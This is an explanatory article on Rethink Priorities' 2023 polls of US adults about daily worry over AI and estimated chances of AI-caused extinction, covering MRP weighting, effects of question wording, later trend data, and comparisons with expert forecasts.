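# Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys on Americans' worry about AI and their estimates of extinction risk

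## The two 2023 polls and how they estimate national opinion

Rethink Priorities is a think tank, founded in 2018, that works on animal welfare, global health, artificial intelligence (AI) and other causes where it thinks extra effort could do a lot of good. It polled US adults about AI on 14 April and 2–3 June 2023, each time using about 2,400 people's answers to estimate the views of all US adults. An estimated 72% of adults in April and 68% in June worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects from day to day. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. But when the June respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%.

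Two of the think tank's researchers, Jamie Elsey and David Moss, wrote both reports. Elsey and Moss (2023) explain in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that the April poll was mainly an attempt to repeat and extend a recent poll by the survey company YouGov, with different wording.

### The polls and the statement that prompted them

On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults three questions, the last of which was how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. According to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned, and 13% were unsure.

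The question order was an obvious weakness, because respondents were asked about extinction straight after a question about pausing AI development that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After comments from journalists and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. This time it asked about the pause after the extinction questions. It first asked about humanity's end from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes. The 10% who called extinction by AI impossible were not asked how concerned they were about it. The result was again 46% concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

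The figure held up despite a fairly serious change of context, but it is less clear what it measures. Early in the second poll, before any cause had been mentioned, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. More people were concerned about AI (46%), and far more about nuclear weapons (two-thirds), although anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war presumably fears extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that contains it. The gap for AI is only three points, about the size of the poll's margin of error. The gap for nuclear weapons is too wide to be explained by sampling error, and it suggests that naming a threat is enough to raise the concern people report.

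Elsey and Moss objected instead that the answer "very concerned" is ambiguous. It may mean that the person thinks extinction by AI is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. A headline about a worried public encourages readers to assume the last meaning. Elsey and Moss therefore asked separately how much people worry in daily life and how likely they think extinction is.

YouGov has kept asking its version of the question, which is about AI causing the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, as YouGov reported that summer. It was 45% in the poll that YouGov (2026) ran from 31 March to 2 April, almost the same as when YouGov first asked three years earlier, despite rapid progress in AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that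 a much higher share, 73%, were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. It is easier to be concerned about a *potential threat* than about the end of the human race, so the difference between 45% and 73% may be due as much to wording as to a change in opinion between the two polls.

Rethink Priorities ran the June poll to find out whether the public agreed with a statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had just published. Leading figures in the AI industry and in AI research had signed the one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. A majority of the public agreed. Rethink Priorities also repeated the daily worry question and asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage.

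### Who answered

Both samples came from Prolific, an online platform whose members take part in studies for pay. Members saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes" and learned the subject after starting, so they could not choose the survey out of an interest in AI. Anyone registered as an adult living in the United States could take part. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for age, sex or anything else.

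| | April poll | June poll |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14 April 2023 | 2–3 June 2023 |
| Respondents | 2,523 | 2,503 |
| Analysed | 2,444 | 2,407 |
| Expected length | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Pay | £0.75 (about $0.93) | £0.60 (about $0.76) |

The second count leaves out the 3% of respondents in April and 4% in June who did not finish, did not meet the criteria or failed an attention check. There were two attention checks, one at the start and one near the end, hidden among questions about the respondent's background. They catch people who click through without reading. They don't screen out people who read a question carefully but have never thought about it before, and Elsey and Moss acknowledge that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions".

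The two versions of the April report differ on the date of the first poll. The PDF gives 14 April throughout, including in the formal disclosures. The version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the passage on worry and in the methodology. The correct date is probably 14 April, because the PDF is consistent. The one-week difference matters only for comparing the answers with particular news stories, and there were many about AI at the time.

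### From 2,400 people to a national estimate

People who take paid online surveys differ from the US population as a whole. To correct for this, Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which has three steps.

The first step fits a statistical model to the sample to estimate how each answer varies with people's characteristics. Rethink Priorities' model used state, region, age bracket, education, household income, sex, race and party identification, along with the Republican share of the state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. It also included interactions between sex and race and between education and age, so that, for example, the difference in attitudes between people with and without a degree could vary with age.

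The model is called "multilevel" because of how it treats small groups. Even with only four brackets each for age, education, income and race, adding two sexes, the 50 states and the District of Columbia makes more than 26,000 kinds of person, and a sample of 2,400 has nobody in most of them. The model therefore shares information between groups. Where it has few respondents from a state, it pulls that state's estimate towards what would be expected from the other states and the state's voting record.

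The second step is to tabulate how many adults of each kind there are in the US population, using counts from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey has no data on party affiliation, so Elsey and Moss estimated it with another model, built on a large election survey from Harvard University.

In the third step the model predicts the answer for every kind of person in the table, and the predictions are averaged in proportion to the counts:

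national estimate = sum of (number of adults in group × predicted share in group) ÷ total number of adults

As an invented example of adjusting for one characteristic, suppose that 70% of a sample but only 35% of the population are graduates, and that 30% of graduates and 24% of other people worry about AI. The raw sample gives 0.70 × 30 + 0.30 × 24 = 28.2%. Using the population's proportions gives 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 24 = 26.1%. Although the sample had twice the population's share of graduates, the estimate moved by only 2.1 points because the two groups differ by only six. An unrepresentative sample distorts the estimate only when the over-represented people answer differently from everyone else. Elsey and Moss found fairly little difference between demographic groups on daily worry, so the adjustment had less to correct there than on the likelihood of extinction, where younger people gave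 higher answers.

Each estimate comes with a 95% interval. The model is Bayesian, so it assigns probabilities to possible values of the national figure, and the interval is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability. In June, for instance, an estimated 13% of adults would have put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%. The margin of error varies by question. The intervals reflect the limited number of respondents and uncertainty about how answers vary with the characteristics in the model. They don't account for other ways in which people on Prolific may differ from everyone else.

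### What the adjustment cannot reach

That possibility is the main weakness of any opt-in sample, which is made up of people who chose to join a panel. MRP relies on the assumption that graduates on Prolific answer like graduates of the same age, income, state and party who are not on it. In the invented example, if 34% of non-graduates outside the panel were worried, rather than 24%, the true national figure would be close to 33%. MRP would still produce an estimate of 26.1%, and no one could detect the error from the data.

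The usual alternative is to draw people at random. Pew Research Center recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult could be selected. For years it gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home, and it now also has a telephone version of its questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov's panel is opt-in, like Prolific's. Agreement between Rethink Priorities and YouGov is therefore much less informative about the sampling than about the wording of the questions, since both polls could be wrong in the same direction.

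Elsey and Moss point to the success of MRP in forecasting elections from unrepresentative polls. That success supports the method, but elections are an easier case. Party and past vote predict the next vote very well, and the vote count later shows whether the forecast was right. Nobody knows which characteristics best predict a person's view of extinction by AI, and there is no equivalent of a vote count to check the estimates against.

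About 7% of US adults said in 2021 that they never used the internet, and no online poll can include them. To check whether this gap affected their results, Elsey and Moss asked respondents how often they went online and weighted the sample again by the answers. They used a different procedure because MRP could not include this variable. The estimates hardly changed. Infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent ones, so excluding people who are never online would, if anything, make the public seem less worried than it is.

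Even if the April poll represents only the 93% of adults who use the internet, most adults nationally would still worry little or not at all about AI. In the poll, 72% gave those answers. The national figure would fall to 67% if every offline adult worried more than that, and rise to 74% if no offline adult did.

The people who are online but would never join a survey panel are a bigger unknown, because there are many more of them. YouGov's second poll suggests that they may matter for the extinction questions. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. The MRP model does not include AI use. If Prolific's members used AI more than other people of the same age and education, the polls would tend to overstate how likely the public thinks extinction is, the opposite of the bias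 from missing offline adults. Some of YouGov's gap must come from age, since people under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. MRP does adjust for age, but it is not known how much of the gap would remain after that adjustment.

Comparing the April poll with the June poll is safer than the other comparisons because both used the same platform, title and model. A fixed bias in who joins Prolific should affect both polls about equally and largely cancel out of any change between them.

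### Whether the pollster has a stake

The research group AI Impacts rates both polls as high-quality in its running list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Beside each, however, it warns that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. It gives the same warning about the pollster Data for Progress, and a shorter version appears in its *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). AI Impacts doesn't name a result that Rethink Priorities held back on either page.

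Rethink Priorities has a position on AI. Peter Wildeford, its co-founder and then co-chief executive, reviewed both reports before publication. According to Rethink Priorities, he has since moved to AI projects and advises the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of the organisation's AI team. By 2025, Rethink Priorities was also providing administrative support to AI safety groups such as Apollo Research, and most of its survey team's projects were private commissions, which gives the team plenty of opportunity to choose what the public sees.

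The June poll contained three further questions about AI, which Elsey and Moss withheld "for private analyses". They disclosed that the questions existed but not their content. If any of them came before the published questions, they could have influenced the answers, much as YouGov's pause question might have done.

However, Rethink Priorities made unusually full disclosures, on the model of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. They cover who paid (Rethink Priorities itself), how recruitment worked, what respondents earned, which exclusions applied and what went into the model. The published results also include low daily worry about AI and AI's last place among the named causes of extinction, which an organisation that wanted to show an alarmed public would have had good reason to leave out. The September press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*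 (2023), puts support for regulation in its headline but reports both of these findings in the text. Selective release remains possible for the three missing questions, but it is a weak explanation for the results that were published.

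## How much Americans worry about AI in daily life

Elsey and Moss wanted to measure anxiety alone, without the ambiguity of "concerned" in YouGov's question. According to AI Impacts, they asked how much people worried in their daily lives about "the negative effects AI could have on your life or on society more broadly". Respondents chose one of five answers, from "not at all" to "nearly all the time".

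A later poll suggests that people can be concerned about AI without being anxious. In spring 2026, YouGov let people select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. 47% chose "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed".

The daily worry question is also ambiguous because it combines effects on the respondent's life with effects on society. In the same 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to affect society negatively, but only 28% expected it to affect their own lives negatively. The worry question also covers lost jobs, scams and any other harm, so it does not measure worry about extinction. The share of people who worry a lot is still a rough upper limit on the share who worry a lot about extinction by AI, since anyone in the second group presumably worries a lot about AI's negative effects.

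| Daily worry | April poll | June poll |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot | 7% | 7% |
| Nearly all the time | 1% | 1% |

The two lowest answers in April add up to 71% here instead of the published 72% because of rounding. In each poll, about 8% worried about AI a lot or nearly all the time, so the share who worried that much about extinction was probably no higher.

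Elsey and Moss call daily worry about AI "quite low", but they acknowledge that they had no figures for worry about other issues, which makes it harder to judge whether these figures are low. Few people may worry "a lot" in daily life about anything that isn't happening to them. If only 3% worried that much about pandemics, 8% for AI would look high.

### The shift between April and June

To compare the two polls, Rethink Priorities used the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other. With only five possible answers, many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half:

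probability of superiority = (pairs where June is higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The figure is 50% when two sets of answers are identical. The figure for June over April can be calculated from the table. For example, a June respondent who answered "a fair amount" is more worried than the 71% of April respondents who gave one of the two lower answers.

- June higher: 0.44 × 0.27 + 0.24 × 0.71 + 0.07 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 36.4%
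- Tied: 0.24 × 0.27 + 0.44 × 0.44 + 0.24 × 0.21 + 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 31.4%
- Probability of superiority: 36.4% + ½ × 31.4% ≈ 52%

This matches the reported figure. The April respondent is more worried in the remaining 32% of pairs, so the June respondent is more worried in only about four more pairs out of every hundred. The result would be the same if three in every hundred adults had gone from not worrying at all to worrying a fair amount and no one else had changed. Rethink Priorities found the estimate uncertain enough that worry may not have changed meaningfully, or may even have fallen very slightly.

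The June survey also showed respondents the CAIS statement on extinction, which could account for some of this small rise if they read it before the worry question. Either way, seven weeks of heavy news coverage, including warnings from leading figures in the AI industry, had at most a slight effect on how much people said they worried day to day.

### What went with worry

Elsey and Moss used a regression on the April answers to estimate how worry varied with each belief, controlling for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. They treated each belief as a series of ordered steps, so that moving from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely" could matter more or less than the next step up. To measure the link between worry and one belief, they varied that belief while keeping the other AI answers at their medians.

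Worry about AI was most strongly linked to expecting it to do more harm than good, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years, and then by expecting AI to become more intelligent than people.

Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. The first is that harms such as job loss are easier to picture than extinction, even for people who believe extinction could happen. People may also feel they can do something about losing a job, and so spend time thinking about how they would adapt. The second is that the question about good and harm covers every kind of concern about AI, while the extinction question covers only one.

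The second explanation seems stronger because the worry question asks about negative effects in general, so it overlaps with the harm question almost by design. Controlling for the harm answer also hides part of the link between extinction estimates and worry. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is likely to expect more harm than good, and the regression doesn't attribute the overlap between those beliefs to either one alone. These results don't show what causes worry, since anxiety may lead people to expect harm, and a single survey can't distinguish that from expected harm making people anxious.

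Worry differed little between demographic groups. People with no more than a high school education were slightly more likely not to worry at all, and people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry a little. Rethink Priorities suggests this may reflect AI's expected effects on white-collar work.

### An unusually hopeful answer on good and harm

People who expected harm from AI tended to worry more, but most people in the April poll did not expect AI to do more harm than good. An estimated 48% expected more good than harm, 31% more harm than good and 19% an even balance, while 2% had no opinion. When Monmouth University asked a similar question in January 2023, only 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts.

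Elsey and Moss describe this as their largest difference from earlier polls and are unsure of the cause. They point out that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people think of hostile machines. They also offered more levels of good and harm than Monmouth did, which gave people with a slight leaning less reason to choose the middle. The extra options could explain the smaller neutral group, but not why the share expecting more harm was ten points lower, since they shouldn't draw people away from a side they would have chosen anyway.

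Other polls from that spring also found more pessimism. AI Impacts lists a Fox News poll from later in April in which 38% of registered voters called AI a good thing for society and 46% called it a bad thing. In a YouGov poll from early June, 29% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 35% expected negative ones. The questions were worded differently, but Rethink Priorities' April poll found the most optimism of the four.

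Prolific's members may be part of the reason. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. Among all adults, only 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one. If Prolific's members used AI more in 2023 than other people with the same demographics, the April poll would have overstated the public's optimism. It would probably also have understated daily worry, because expecting harm was closely linked with worry.

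Recent polls are negative, though the balance of opinion in 2023 is uncertain. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in September 2026 that more people expected harm than good from AI in their day-to-day lives.

### Worry since 2023

Rethink Priorities has repeated the worry question in Pulse, a larger survey of US adults about charitable giving and several causes the organization works on. *Pulse 2024*, which Elsey and Moss published under their forum names (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), reported the answers of 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. The second wave surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 (Rethink Priorities, 2025).

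| Survey | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time | Probability of superiority over April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 44% | 21% | 8% | – |
| June 2023 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% | 52% |
| July–September 2024 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| February–April 2025 | 19% | 37% | 29% | about 15% | 59% |

The share of Americans who worried about AI at least a fair amount in their daily lives rose from 29% to about 44% in two years, though a majority still worried only a little or not at all.

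Rethink Priorities wrongly takes its comparisons with the two 2023 polls to mean that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. If nobody's answer had changed, the probability of superiority would be 50%, and the same reading would imply that half of all adults had become more worried.

The statistic compares pairs of different people, one from each survey, so it doesn't measure how any one person changed. Based on the rounded answers in the table, the 2025 respondent was more worried in only about 45% of pairs. About 28% were ties, half of which count towards the 59%. The table is consistent with only 15% of adults having become more worried while everyone else felt the same, but also with many more having become worried while others became less so. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require surveying the same people again.

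Neither wave tested why worry rose. Jamie E and David_Moss suggest greater use of tools such as ChatGPT and media coverage of the risks as possible causes. Fear for one's own job seems an unlikely cause, since YouGov found that the share of American workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025. It was 36% in the spring 2026 poll. Growing fear of extinction is not a good explanation either, because concern about AI ending the human race fell by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025 while daily worry rose. People seem to have become more worried about AI's effects on society other than extinction.

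Most of the rise in daily worry came before the second wave. The probability of superiority of 2025 over 2024 was only 51% (interval 50% to 52%), where 50% would mean no difference. Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI. It planned to check this with a third wave later in 2025 but does not appear to have published one. It had hoped to run Pulse every month, which would have shown how people reacted to particular events, but ran it less often because of funding.

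Other polls cast doubt on a lasting plateau. The share of Americans who told YouGov they expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, so much of the increase came during or after Pulse's second wave. The share was 46% in spring 2026, and by then concern about AI ending the human race had almost returned to its 2023 level. Neither question measures daily worry, and nobody seems to have asked a national sample the original question since April 2025.

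Worry about AI has also become more politically divided. Daily worry varied little between demographic groups in April 2023, but by early 2025 Rethink Priorities found more of it among Democrats than Republicans, and more among women and people on lower incomes. The summary gives White adults as more worried and the main text gives non-white adults, so that result is unreliable. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's headline calls this concern "worry", a reading Elsey and Moss had warned against three years earlier. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

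### Thinking extinction likely without making AI a priority

The 2023 polls did not compare AI with other issues, but a 2026 poll for the magazine The Argument did so in part. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

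That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures very approximate, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people named it as a top issue.

"Don't care" is too strong, because a person limited to two choices could worry about AI every day and still choose the cost of living and health care. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this with the reaction to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which earlier polls had not fully predicted.

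A test of campaign messages had similar results. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20–21 October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

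This fits the idea that people respond more to harms they can picture, but it is fairly weak evidence. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people. Nobody had to sign anything, either. With only three messages per theme, one bad message could lower a theme's average substantially. Trippenbach and colleagues found that this happened to mental health because of a single message about an AI therapist.

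People may support action on AI without being worried about it. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tried to raise concern about catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Even so, respondents supported all six of the policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Similarly, in the April 2023 poll, 70% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, although 72% worried about AI little or not at all.

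## How likely and how soon Americans think extinction from AI is

In April, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next 10 years and in the next 50, with answers on a verbal scale starting from "not at all likely". In June, it asked for a percentage chance of extinction by 2100.

### Ten years, fifty years and no time limit

In April, an estimated 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely", chosen by 66% for 10 years and 46% for 50 years. Rethink Priorities' June report cites the 66% without giving the period, but the 46% is the better comparison with a question about 2100.

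The same week, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without setting a time limit, and 44% said it was at least somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss note that these respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The difference in time frame probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys. In the same YouGov poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within a decade, and 51% within a thousand years. The answer options also differed. "Somewhat likely" is arguably weaker than "moderately likely", and Rethink Priorities offered "only slightly likely" to people who had doubts but didn't want to rule extinction out.

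The figures are much higher still when people are asked about a catastrophe instead of extinction. AI Impacts lists a July 2023 poll of voters conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. In that poll, 86% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", and 7% said it was not at all likely. A catastrophic event could be far smaller than extinction, and it is easier to agree that something could happen than that it will.

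In Rethink Priorities' April poll, the older people were, the less likely they were to see any real chance of extinction from AI. YouGov found a similar age pattern for extinction from any cause, which 30% of adults under 30 and 13% of those 65 and older thought at least somewhat likely within a decade. The gap was smaller over longer periods. Young people seem more inclined to believe that some disaster is close, which would raise their estimates of the risk from AI whatever they thought of the technology.

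### Expecting AI to become more intelligent than people

Far more people expected AI to overtake human intelligence than expected it to cause extinction. In April, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. AI Impacts gives the full set of answers:

| AI becoming more intelligent than people | April poll |
|---|---|
| It already is | 10% |
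| Extremely likely | 15% |
| Highly likely | 19% |
| Moderately likely | 22% |
| Only slightly likely | 15% |
| Not at all likely | 15% |

YouGov's large poll from earlier that month had a similar result, with 6% saying AI was already more intelligent and 57% saying it was likely to become so. In the Rethink Priorities poll, older adults were much more sceptical than younger ones, and women were more sceptical than men.

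At least 45% of adults expected AI to overtake people but didn't think extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. This figure assumes that all of the 22% who did think extinction that likely also expected AI to overtake people. The question about AI overtaking people said "eventually", so the 45% may have thought that such AI was more than 50 years away. But other surveys suggest that many Americans expected it soon. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Only 12% of respondents expected the outcome to be extremely bad, a category that included extinction. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, within five years. A likelier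 explanation seems to be that many people don't believe that a more intelligent AI would kill everyone.

### Guessing what other people believe

People may not answer honestly about extinction because they fear sounding unhinged if they call it likely or naive if they call it absurd. Elsey and Moss therefore also asked respondents what share of the population would call extinction by AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years. The idea is that people who hide an embarrassing opinion have no reason to misreport how common it is among others.

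Respondents chose from brackets such as 0–10% and 10–20%. An estimated 64% chose one of the two lowest, and 0–10% was the most popular. To get an average from brackets, Elsey and Moss fitted a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*:

height of the curve at *x* ∝ *x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1), with mean *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Fitting means finding the *a* and *b* that best reproduce the share of answers in each bracket. For example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.5 would put 63% of guesses below 20%, with a mean of 18% and a median of 14%. The published estimates are close, with a mean of 18% and a median of 13%.

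Both figures are higher than the 9% who expressed the belief themselves, which, taken at face value, suggests that some people were hiding it. But Elsey and Moss note that people may overestimate how worried others are, or struggle with an unfamiliar kind of question, and that their data can't show which explanation is right. Careless guessing would also push the average up even if everyone were honest, because if the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high. The check is more useful for showing how large the problem could be. Even if the mean guess of 18% were the true figure, more than four in five adults would still not think extinction within 10 years moderately likely.

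### Three summaries of the June answers

In June, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI development was to lead to human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

One set of answers can produce all three summaries. For example, ten hypothetical respondents might answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 78%.

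- The most common answer (the mode) is 1%.
- The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10% and 20%, so it is 15%.
- The mean is the total, 260, divided by ten, which is 26%.

Three people's answers account for 188 of the 260 points. If the last of them had said 98% instead of 78%, the mean would have risen from 26% to 28% and the other two figures would have stayed the same. Six of the ten people answered below the mean.

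The median is the best guide to what a person in the middle of the population thinks, and it means that about half of adults would put the chance of extinction at 15% or more. The mean, 26%, is useful for pooling everyone's beliefs into one probability, with each person counting equally, but it poorly describes what most people said. The mode shows where answers cluster. It is the least precise of the three, because 13% chose exactly zero and Rethink Priorities estimated that share with a separate model. The reported mode of "around 1%" probably means that answers bunch near the bottom of the scale, not that 1 was the most popular number.

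Rethink Priorities warned that the mean estimate could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution. It also advised people who communicate about AI risk to remember that many in their audience will start out thinking that extinction from AI is very unlikely.

### The public and the experts

Rethink Priorities compared these answers with estimates collected by the blogger Scott Alexander. They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone. The median in a survey of AI researchers was around 5–10%. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public was "not obviously very out of step" with people who study the risk.

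Almost any public estimate would fall within a range of 2% to more than 90%, so the researchers' median is a better benchmark. The public's median of 15% is one and a half to three times as high. But the researchers answered a different question. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, for example, they estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if machines reached human level. That question covers outcomes other than extinction and has no deadline of 2100.

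A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, allows a fairer comparison. The institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, about threats to humanity. The final median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

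The institute asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions, and their median estimate was 2%. This suggests the public is slightly less pessimistic than AI experts, whereas Rethink Priorities' figures suggest it is more pessimistic.

The choice of experts matters at least as much. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. The attendees had chosen to come and had just heard the case for the risk, so their estimates are very weak evidence of what other people think. The question also assumed that nothing would hold AI development back and included outcomes that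 people would survive.

### Whether the percentages are probabilities

The estimates from ordinary people vary far more than those from experts, depending on how the question is put.

| Survey | Period | Form of answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | by 2100 | a percentage | 15% |
| Public First, March 2023 | next 100 years | one of six options | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | by 2100 | a percentage | 2% |
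| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | by 2100 | "1 in X", after examples of rare events | 1 in 30 million |

AI Impacts notes that 1% was the third-lowest of the six options offered by Public First, a polling company, so it was near the middle of the list. People who have never thought about a question may assume that the middle option is reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same habit would push answers up toward 50, which could explain some of the difference between 1% and 15%.

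Public First also asked people who chose an option below 1% for their reasons. The most common, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilization. That is a reason to rank AI below other threats, but it is little reason to put the chance at 0.5% rather than 5%. Many people seem to have used the scale to show that they didn't consider AI the main danger.

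After the graduates had given their percentages, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to them with about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1 in X". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described this work on a podcast published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

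The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up introduced both an odds format and examples, and readers of the institute's report have disagreed about which caused the drop. Some attribute it to the format. They argue that people see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries, so someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. Others think the examples caused the drop by suggesting that very small chances were the appropriate kind of answer.

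Research on how people read risks gives some support to the first view. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than something that happens to 1 in 20. If odds make a danger feel larger, people need smaller odds to express the same feeling. But this research concerns how people react to numbers they are shown, and the effect is probably far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop.

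The second view has more direct evidence. The institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and Karger reports that several people chose the lowest number on offer. Their answers depended on where the list stopped. Karger notes that they may have been bad at judging small chances, or may only have meant that the risk was very low. The examples therefore seem to explain at least part of the drop, though the format may have contributed too.

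To separate the effects of the two changes, a test would need one group that gives percentages after seeing rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of being killed by lightning, and another that gives odds after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The institute's published comparison has neither group.

The result also does not show that the lower number is more accurate, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. In 2024, Karger described a study led by Pavel Atanasov that instead asked about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, to see which way of asking gave the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods worked better than others, but the institute does not appear to have published the full findings.

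Another approach is to trust people who forecast well in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Among the members of the public surveyed, however, better short-run forecasters tended to give lower estimates of the risk.

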